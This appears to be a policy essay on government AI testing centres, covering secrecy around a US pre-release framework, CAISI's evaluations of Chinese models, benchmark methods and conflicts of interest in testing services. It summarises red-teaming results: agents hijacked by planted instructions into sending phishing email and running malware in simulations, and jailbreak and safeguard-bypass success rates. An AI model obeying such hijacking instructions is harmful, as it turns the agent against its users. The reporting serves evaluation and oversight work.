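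An administration that wants American AI to win has a reason to publish its rivals' faults and keep quiet about American companies' faults. There is also an innocent explanation. GLM-5.2 was already available to download, and Kimi K3's developer planned to release its weights by 27 July, so an attacker could learn much of what was in the reports by trying the models. American developers, however, give the centre unreleased models and technical details in confidence. The Kimi K3 comparison also included results for American models, so there wasn't a complete ban on publishing information about them.

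Under the October guidance, information still goes from companies to the government. According to the National Law Review, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, and voluntarily tell the centre and the NSA about incidents and near misses. An incident counts only if the agent took significant actions without being instructed to, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. If developers follow this advice, the centre will learn considerably more about how AI systems fail, but that information may not reach the public.

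### The framework nobody outside may read

The testing framework required by the June order is more secret than CAISI's assessments. In early August an official told reporters that the administration had finished it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The White House had still not released the document on 10 September, when CBS News covered it again.

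On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. Like Budd, they based their argument on competitiveness. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports their warning that companies and governments may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process in Washington can suddenly cut off access to American ones. The senators wanted Congress to put public rules into law.

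Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against the concentration of executive power, requested the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, subject to exemptions. The group sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, with no outside oversight. The group does not oppose testing, and Allen writes that frontier models should be tested rigorously.

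A White House spokesperson said in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the administration wouldn't "broadcast" information to everyone just because it was unclassified. In mid-September the two sides narrowed the request to four subjects: the framework itself, the terms on which companies join the Gold Eagle vulnerability programme, the identities of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for all this.

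The government answered on 30 October by withholding everything. It did so despite the agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and claimed that it could not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to provide, which describes each record without revealing it:

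| Records | Pages | Dates | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged government advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

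According to this short index, officials were clearing trusted partners for early access to a model by 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. The companies involved were therefore following the government's decisions before it had finished its rules. The only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft of the order from nine days before Trump signed it. The index lists no terms for joining Gold Eagle.

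Some of the grounds for withholding the framework look weaker than others. The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified material. That is slightly at odds with the spokesperson's remark about unclassified things, though the spokesperson may have meant other documents. The privilege for internal deliberation generally protects advice given before a decision, not the decision itself. A court may have to decide whether a document from 31 July was still advice or already the policy. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on this by 6 November.

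### The case for secrecy and its cost

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the questions in a classified benchmark could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then mean very little. Thieves could use a list of the banks and power companies with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to steal it. The government also says it drew up the list of trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists, and developers might stop sharing those lists if the government published names from them.

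None of this explains very well why the public can't know which official decides, how long a decision takes or whether a company can appeal. Publishing the deadline for a review wouldn't help an attacker. A seven-page framework could contain only sensitive thresholds, but that would be odd for a voluntary scheme, since companies presumably want to know the rules before they join.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. Publishing AI test results can be riskier, because a detailed account of a successful cyberattack can help the next attacker. UK AISI handles this risk by publishing outcomes, such as how often a model completed a task. It does this for models as capable as the American ones that CAISI tests, which is fairly strong evidence that a centre can publish some results while protecting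 dangerous details.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling honest officials from lenient ones. If the NSA clears an American model, a bank in Frankfurt can't tell whether the model passed a hard test, passed an easy one or was cleared because the developer's chief executive had connections. The bank could rely on a private evaluator instead, but the Associated Press points out that the big developers can limit such evaluators' access and stop using them. A government centre is useful to the bank partly because a developer can't hire a different one, but the bank loses much of this benefit if the centre's results stay secret.

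### Whether findings changed a model or its release

Developers have changed models because of a centre's findings. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that UK AISI had found in it. Developers' documents for later models list other flaws that the institute found.

Much of this evidence comes from the developers themselves. They have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so the flaws were probably real. But reporting a flaw that the company has fixed makes a launch look more careful than reporting one it has decided to leave unfixed, so the published lists probably contain too many fixed flaws. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the institute. OpenAI's own testers might have found some of the same weaknesses a week later, or a criminal might have found them after the launch.

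There is much less evidence that a centre's findings have changed a release. The US government altered several releases in 2026, including by blocking Mythos and Fable 5. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, according to the senators' letter. But Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both cases.

CAISI may have mattered more than this suggests. A classified briefing could have changed an official's mind without any journalist hearing of it, and a developer could have delayed a model after a private warning. Under the present rules, outsiders could not tell such a success from a test that everyone ignored.

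## Testing foreign models while promoting domestic ones

From June 2025, when it became CAISI, to the autumn of 2026, the American centre published at least six reports on Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's releases includes none devoted to an American model in that time. Because the centre also has to support the adoption of American AI, it has an interest in how the Chinese models score.

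Falsifying the scores would be risky because nearly all the Chinese models are open-weight, so a university in another country can download the same files, run the same public benchmarks and publish conflicting results. A centre's interest in promoting domestic models is more likely to affect which American models the testers choose for comparison, how they set up each model, and which findings come first in the press release.

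### DeepSeek, September 2025

The first report responded to an instruction in the AI Action Plan to study Chinese frontier models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. The main results were:

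- **Capability:** the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** one American model cost 35% less on average to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking:** agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
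- **Jailbreaking:** with a common trick for getting past refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Political content:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

For both security tests, CAISI gave the figure for DeepSeek's most secure model, so it didn't pick the easiest target.

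In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further than these results, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek did trail GPT-5. But gpt-oss was the only American model in the comparison that customers could download and run themselves, as they can with DeepSeek's. In a table CAISI published that December, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, including software engineering (54.8% against 42.6%), and lost only on the two cyber benchmarks.

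Lutnick's second claim was about foreign AI in general, but every foreign model in the test came from one Chinese company. The results therefore provide no evidence about a French model, for example, though they are a good reason not to let an agent built on R1-0528 read a company's email.

Lawmakers soon used the report to argue for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The hijacking results support a ban better than Lutnick's remarks about dominance do, because a government can sensibly buy a product that isn't the world's best but shouldn't buy one that strangers can easily take over.

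### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next report was much drier. It covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI compared it with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three DeepSeek models on eight benchmarks in cyber, software, science and mathematics. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model yet from a Chinese developer, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models, particularly on cyber and software tasks that require an agent.

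The report gave figures for censorship and downloads but not for cost, hijacking or jailbreaking. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. The press release includes no statement from Lutnick.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported the results in May. It compared the model with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, two of which were kept private to keep them out of training data. One was part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and only a few outsiders may have seen that part. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built itself. In it, a model has to rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

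Six of the nine results show where V4 fell behind:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
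| PortBench (software) | Held back | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held back | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |

V4 nearly matched the best American models in science and mathematics but fell far behind on both benchmarks whose questions are unpublished. One would expect this if V4's training data had included some public questions. But V4 also did badly on the cyber benchmark, which is public, so it may instead be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks.

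CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI then converted ability to a points scale on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance, on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving.

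CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. These precautions make it harder for a tester to pick favourable comparisons, but CAISI still had to choose the tests and how to weight them. It gave equal weight to each of five subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine benchmarks. A team that weighted mathematics more heavily would have ranked V4 higher.

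### The choice of comparison and the price

The American model behind the 35% cost saving in 2025 was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios. CAISI compared this smaller OpenAI model with DeepSeek's best, and i-HLS reports that CAISI said it had matched the models by performance rather than size. That is fair despite the apparent mismatch, since a hospital that wants summaries of its discharge letters cares about their quality and cost, not the model's size.

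CAISI repeated the cost comparison for V4 and got the opposite result. It ruled out American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the fragments of text developers charge for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. In the heading for this result, CAISI stated that V4 cost less than other models of similar capability.

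CAISI counted the full cost of solving each task, which is better than comparing list prices. In spring 2026, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from V4 and $4.50 from GPT-5.4 mini, so V4 would lose its price advantage on output if it needed about 30% more tokens to solve the same problem. However, CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out the cost of failed attempts.

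By November 2026 even politicians hostile to Chinese AI accepted that price was part of its appeal. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China concluded that American companies were turning to Chinese models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model competed at the price and performance the market wanted. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that Airbnb had used Alibaba's models in customer support and that the company behind the coding tool Cursor had built its main model on one of Moonshot's. These firms could presumably have bought GPT-5-mini, but some may have wanted a model they could modify, which a comparison of prices per task does not measure.

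CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper, which is probably the best evidence in these reports that its staff base their conclusions on what they measure. The finding gave American companies a reason to buy a Chinese model, and no rule required CAISI to publish it so prominently.

### Downloaded weights and filtered products

A customer who uses a closed American model gets the developer's filters along with it, but one who downloads a Chinese model gets only the model. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights in 2025, as Ticong reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), and did the same with most later Chinese models. Its tests of safeguards can therefore compare an American model with filters to a Chinese model without them.

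CAISI's July 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 acknowledges that tests of the developers' own hosted services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI added no filters to the Chinese models because customers who run them on their own servers have none unless they add them. The comparison is accurate for those customers, but it may understate the model's safety for people who use Z.ai's website.

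In the same report, CAISI tested American models in two set-ups. It switched their filters off to measure capability and left them on to measure safeguards, since the public gets the models with filters on. Each set-up suits what it measures, but a reader who treats the report as a contest between American and foreign models will credit the American ones with both their unfiltered capability and their filtered safety, a combination no customer can buy. The difference probably matters little in mathematics and a good deal in cyber.

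Anthropic published a similar comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had a commercial reason to publish this. The underlying point is still sound, because nobody can force a filter on people who run a model themselves.

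CAISI's treatment of GLM-5.2 counts against the idea that it sets Chinese models up to fail. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, though attacks tailored to it were more successful. In March, a NIST slide advertised a CAISI system that shows "how much more vulnerable" Chinese models are. By July, the centre had reported that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, although less robust than the closed American ones.

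### Tests of political content

The Action Plan directed CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The 2025 report used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to i-HLS. CAISI also put the questions to American models, but the test was easy for them because nobody had trained them to satisfy Chinese censors. Questions about American politics might have been a harder test for them.

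The plan was also inconsistent about falsehoods. NIST's slides show that the plan required the agency to remove references to misinformation from its general guidance on AI risk. NIST was therefore supposed to measure misleading answers when they favoured the Chinese government, but stop mentioning misinformation when advising American companies about their own products.

The test is still useful in practice. A school that adopts a chatbot for history lessons needs to know whether it will give false answers about Tiananmen Square, whatever the government's motive for testing it. When asked in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking gave answers that agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, roughly the same share as DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English its answers agreed with 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with hardly any. A tester who wanted only to discredit the model could have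 left out the results for the other languages.

This kind of test would be more convincing if people outside the US government wrote the questions and the questions covered several governments' official positions, including Washington's. The results for Chinese models might not change much, but readers in third countries such as Indonesia would have more reason to accept them.

### The missing reports on American models

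CAISI's reports on Chinese models also include results for American ones. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved 71% of one set of cyber challenges. But the centre has published nothing that focuses on an American product and lists its faults, partly because developers share unreleased models on confidential terms.

Access agreements and secrecy don't explain why CAISI published no separate report on gpt-oss. OpenAI had released the weights, so CAISI could have tested the model exactly as it tested DeepSeek's, and it already had most of the results. A report might have found that gpt-oss was safer than the Chinese models, or that all open-weight models share some of the same weaknesses. The second finding would have made the headline about open-weight models rather than China.

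The imbalance can mislead even if every published figure is correct. Suppose a bank's security officer reads six reports that each list weaknesses in Chinese models, but none on the American model she uses. She may conclude that the American model has no comparable weaknesses, although CAISI has not said so.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Testers often express the gap between two countries' models in months. They find an older American model that performs about as well as the new Chinese one and count the months since its release. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind because it performed like GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched models that were two months old.

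Two outside estimates cover only cyber. One comes from UK AISI's study of open-weight models. The other, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a combined cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model.

| Tester | Chinese model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 |
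| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The number of months given for GLM-5.2 is based on the release dates of the American models that CAISI considered similar, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

CAISI's eight-month estimate covers mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, which UK AISI didn't test, so the difference between it and the British figure can't simply be attributed to bias. Epoch's figure is for a later Chinese model. CAISI's two general estimates also differ in method, because the July report left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks on which V4 had done worst. That omission may account for part of the apparent catching up between May and July.

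Small differences in score also change the date. V4 scored 800 points, about the same as GPT-5 according to CAISI, and Opus 4.6, released about six months after GPT-5, scored 999. That is a gain of roughly 33 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 was 28 points, which alone could shift the date by almost a month either way. The method also counts from public releases, so it gives little information about models that a company has finished but not yet released.

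The fairest comparison is on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, which CAISI and UK AISI both tested. CAISI found a gap of about four months, at the short end of UK AISI's range, so it rated the Chinese model at least as favourably as UK AISI did. If CAISI had been deliberately understating Chinese capability, this is one of the places where the bias should have appeared.

But a high cyber score for a Chinese model can also serve some American interests. Officials who want customers to buy American have a reason to describe Chinese models as weak, but officials who want to ban those models have a reason to describe them as dangerously strong. UK AISI's results agree with the American ones, so a crude bias in the measurements is unlikely in either direction. There could still be bias in the choice of models to report on, which UK AISI did not check.

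UK AISI and CAISI ran a more direct check when they jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. They gave it a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers warned that the network had no active defenders. They also ran only a few evaluations, because they tested the model on a hosted service before its weights were public, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

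That month, Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index from the private firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By September it had fallen to ninth. A model can be near the frontier in general ability but well behind it in cyber capabilities, and a few American releases can change its rank within weeks. Lutnick nevertheless reportedly cited the joint test as proof of American dominance.

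### Tests by other governments

Japan's AI Safety Institute has since tested a Chinese model too. Its evaluation of GLM-5.3, published on 30 October 2026, found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing code that exploits software flaws, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In September, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan has its own disputes with China, but its institute has no duty to promote American AI, so its result is a useful check on CAISI's.

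Some Chinese commentators see the American assessments as part of a campaign against Chinese companies. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues in its introduction to a translated think tank report that American hawks use talk of security threats to lobby for suppressing China's technology. The report, by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind and called for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release.

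The three-day deadline is a bad idea even for someone who shares the think tank's worries, because it would leave hardly any time for elicitation. CAISI took about a month to report on GLM-5.2. Its joint report on Kimi K3 appeared a week after release and was much thinner.

A Chinese state laboratory that tested American models would face the same temptations as CAISI. It could compare GPT-5.5 with whichever Chinese model suited its argument, ask about American politics, and publish only the foreign results. It would also have more trouble getting access, because the best American models are closed. It could test them only as a customer, with the filters on, and only if the developer gave it an account. American readers would be right to ask for its questions, its settings and its results for Chinese models before believing its main finding.

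## Standards, tools and other services to companies

Evaluation centres also help companies and public bodies run their own tests. UK AISI gives away the software behind many of its evaluations. The American centre writes voluntary guidance, has built a benchmark with a private firm, and advises federal agencies on testing models they might buy. Singapore arranges trials for companies. Two writers want UK AISI to help build an industry of private testers. These services promote AI by helping companies or spreading its use, whether or not promotion is part of the centre's mandate.

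Services to companies can also leave a centre judging its own work. Suppose officials advise a bank on how to stop its customer-service agent from leaking account details. The bank follows the advice, and a year later the same officials test the agent. If it leaks, their advice was probably bad. They may look less hard for leaks, or attribute one to an unusual setting, without intending to deceive. Accountants call this a self-review threat. It is worst when the advice is specific to one product and the same people later test that product.

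### Voluntary guidance

Most of the American centre's guidance is too general to create much of a self-review problem. NIST lists publications on the statistics of evaluation, on monitoring AI after release, and on the risks that developers should assess. If one company's model fails a test, nobody will conclude that guidance written for hundreds of companies was wrong. Outsiders can also use the guidance to check the centre's own evaluations. For example, CAISI advises evaluators to state their aims before testing, so a reader can ask to see the aims it set for its test of Kimi K3.

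The risk is greater when a standard is meant to get people to use AI. NIST promises that one of the centre's standards initiatives will ensure that the next generation of AI is "widely adopted with confidence". For example, a standard for agents might require them to resist 90% of known hijacking attacks because the leading products already resist 92%. The standard would reassure buyers without making any product safer, and the centre that wrote it would be reluctant to report that 90% was too low.

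### Inspect

UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* says this was the first time a state-backed body had released an AI safety testing platform for wider use, and presents it as a step towards "safe innovation". In June 2026 the institute also opened up parts of its other research software.

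An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model works through them, and a scorer that marks the results. The solver can give the model tools or hold a long conversation with it, and the scorer can use a second model to do the marking. Other people can add their own methods as separate packages, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation.

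This makes disagreements much easier to resolve. If an outside researcher gets 40% on a published cyber test where the institute got 60%, she can compare the two set-ups and find out whether the prompt, the tools or the scorer made the difference. The best argument for the centres' technical services is that publishing a centre's methods lets outsiders catch its mistakes, including any that happen to suit its host department. OpenUK's *UK AI Safety Institute’s Inspect Testing Platform* (2024) argued similarly that shared tools would let researchers, governments and developers work together and make testing more transparent.

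Besides the software, the researcher needs the test questions and the model, and the institute can't give her either for its most sensitive tests. techUK (2024), the trade body for British technology companies, reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish only selected results. An outsider can therefore use Inspect to repeat a public benchmark on a released model, but not to repeat a secret biology test on an unreleased model that has no safeguards.

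Shared software can also spread errors. If a scorer wrongly accepts incomplete answers, every laboratory that uses it will report the same inflated result, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that evaluators in the United States already use Inspect. If CAISI and UK AISI both ran it on GLM-5.2, their similar findings are slightly weaker evidence than if they had used unrelated software. However, UK AISI has accepted contributions from hundreds of users, who have presumably found faults its own staff missed.

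Companies can use Inspect to practise for a government test. This does little harm if the centre keeps its test questions private, and it does some good if it leads the company to fix a real weakness. Releasing the software doesn't involve advising on anyone's product, so it gives the institute a reason to defend Inspect but no new reason to defend the models it tests.

### DualChem and Scale AI

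The American centre's work with Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, is harder to judge. On 28 October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help a graduate student with an experiment or someone making a weapon. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the US AI Safety Institute announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CAISSI and other federal specialists helped define the scope and question categories, and chemistry experts wrote the questions.

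Scale then tested more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and 48% with a model's help. The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop she had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

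The gain of 16 percentage points is worrying, but it doesn't show how much a model would help a beginner, because the participants already had chemistry degrees. Answering questions is also easier than making a substance in a laboratory. The finding about refusals is more useful for judging the partnership, because Scale published it even though it reflects badly on developers. Scale also released results for the models it tested, at a time when CAISI had published no new assessment devoted to an American model.

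Scale has close ties to the companies whose models it tests. Its main business has been supplying developers with training data. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Meta, which develops frontier models, is therefore a large shareholder in a firm that helped write a government test for them.

These ties matter because DualChem's value depends on keeping its questions secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions had to be ones no model had seen, but Scale's own staff know them. If the chemists who wrote the questions also wrote training material for a developer, that developer's next model might score higher on DualChem than its general knowledge of chemistry would justify, even if nobody leaked anything. There is no sign that this has happened. CAISSI could guard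 against it by adding some questions that Scale has never seen.

The partnership is also good for Scale's business. Fenkell said the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cared about, but that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. That division is right, but it will be hard to maintain if most of the people who understand the tests work for Scale. Sehwag's announcement appears above an invitation to talk to Scale's sales staff. The centre also has a partner that is not a company, as NIST lists a similar research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

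### Helping the government to buy AI

In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, with testing for USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models before their agencies decide what to buy. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two bodies will write guidelines for testing before deployment and build tools for measuring performance afterwards. CAISI will also help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real office work.

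GSA wants agencies to adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". These aims can conflict. Suppose a veterans' hospital tries a model that summarises patient records, and finds that 3% of the summaries leave out a drug allergy. The hospital could adopt the model now and warn its doctors, or wait for a better one. The choice is the hospital's, but CAISI's advice on which errors to count, and how many are too many, will influence it.

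Before the federal government buys a model, its interest in adoption probably makes the testing better, because a buyer wants to know about flaws such as the missing allergies and a developer can't easily ignore such a large customer. The incentives change after the purchase, when the government is in the same position as the bank in the earlier example. If 50,000 employees rely on a model that CAISI's methods helped to select, a serious new flaw will embarrass the centre as well as the developer.

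A purchasing test also carries a political risk, because it could easily be extended to check political content. Neither agency mentioned such content when announcing the agreement, but FedScoop's report on it noted that the administration had tried to tighten its control over AI outputs that don't align with its policies.

### Trials for companies

Singapore's promotional work is mostly with companies that use AI, rather than developers of frontier models. In 2025 its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested whole applications in their working settings. This is useful because an application can fail even when its model works well, for example if a hospital connects the model to the wrong database.

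Private firms did the testing, so Singapore's officials weren't evaluating their own advice. The officials still had an interest in the pilot going well. Few companies will join a trial that might publicly embarrass them, so the organisers have a reason to publish general lessons and leave out the failures. The companies learn a lot from such a trial, but the public can't tell which products to avoid.

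Self-review is more of a problem in the European Union's regulatory sandboxes, where a national authority guides a company while it develops and tests an AI system. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the act. This is fair, since the company did what officials told it to do, but it means that an authority gives up some of its power to penalise a company when it gives that company guidance.

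### A British testing industry

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that UK AISI should "anchor" a domestic assurance industry, meaning private firms that test AI systems or check claims about them. They wrote in a personal capacity, shortly after the White House interrupted the institute's access to American models. They wanted the institute to have something to offer besides pre-deployment testing.

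Under their plan, the institute would keep developing Inspect until it became the industry's standard tool, which would lower costs for new firms and give British ones an advantage. The institute would also help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may insist on domestic testers. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of laboratories and inspectors, could then certify the firms that met those requirements.

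Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy and supports 12,500 jobs. They cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but that would require almost twentyfold growth in about four years, so the estimate is more of a hope than a forecast. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate, and they warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff or taking the lead in spreading AI through the public sector.

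Promoting testing firms can conflict with a centre's own testing work, though it looks safer than promoting AI developers because testing firms make money by finding faults. The firms also need customers, and a developer will usually prefer a tester who is quick and agreeable. Suppose a certified firm in Leeds approves an agent that controls part of the power grid, and UK AISI later finds that an attacker can hijack the agent. Publishing the finding would protect the grid but damage the testing industry that the institute had helped to create.

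The plan reduces this conflict by leaving certification to UKAS. The institute would still have helped write the requirements that the firm met, so it would partly be reviewing its own work. It already works with private testers, though it has no duty to help them grow. For example, UK AISI ran an exercise with the company Grey Swan that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents.

### What the rules for laboratories and inspectors would allow

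Other industries have long had to decide when a tester can do other work for the people it tests, and two international standards set out the usual answers. Both are useful for judging these services, although they were not written for AI.

ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories. Genorma's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2017) records that ISO confirmed the current edition, published in 2017, in August 2023. The standard requires impartiality, which it defines as objectivity, meaning that a laboratory either has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they don't affect its work. The laboratory must continually look for risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, finances, contracts and marketing, and show how it removes or minimises them. It doesn't have to be independent, and a manufacturer can own it.

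Italy's accreditation body, ACCREDIA, has published examples of laboratory arrangements it accepts and rejects (ACCREDIA, 2022). It allows a laboratory's owner to also design pollution-control systems, provided that functionally independent staff do the testing, the laboratory can trace its data at every stage, and its risk analysis covers the conflict of interest. It rejects a company laboratory whose manager reports to the head of production, and one that skips the risk assessment because it only does testing.

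ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, which combines measurement with professional judgement. A tester who counts how many attacks get past a model's safeguards is doing laboratory work, while one who decides whether the safeguards are good enough for a hospital is closer to an inspector. ISO published a new edition on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. All of them have to be impartial, but ISO (2026) has reduced the types of independence from three to two:

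- **Type A:** the body is independent of everyone involved, including purchasers and regulators. Neither it nor the legal entity it belongs to can design, supply, buy, own or use the items it inspects, or competing ones. It can share senior managers with an organisation that does so only if they can't influence the inspection.
- **Type non-A:** the body doesn't meet those conditions, but it separates inspection from its other work. The same person can't normally design or supply an item and also inspect it.

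These conditions come from *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide by NATA, Australia's accreditation body. The verdicts below on the centres' services are judgements based on these conditions and the laboratory rules. An accreditor with access to the centres' internal procedures might disagree.

| Service | Laboratory rules (17025) | Inspection rules (17020) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Meets them | No obstacle to Type A, since the software is not the item under test |
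| General guidance | Meets them if the centre records the self-review risk | No obstacle to Type A |
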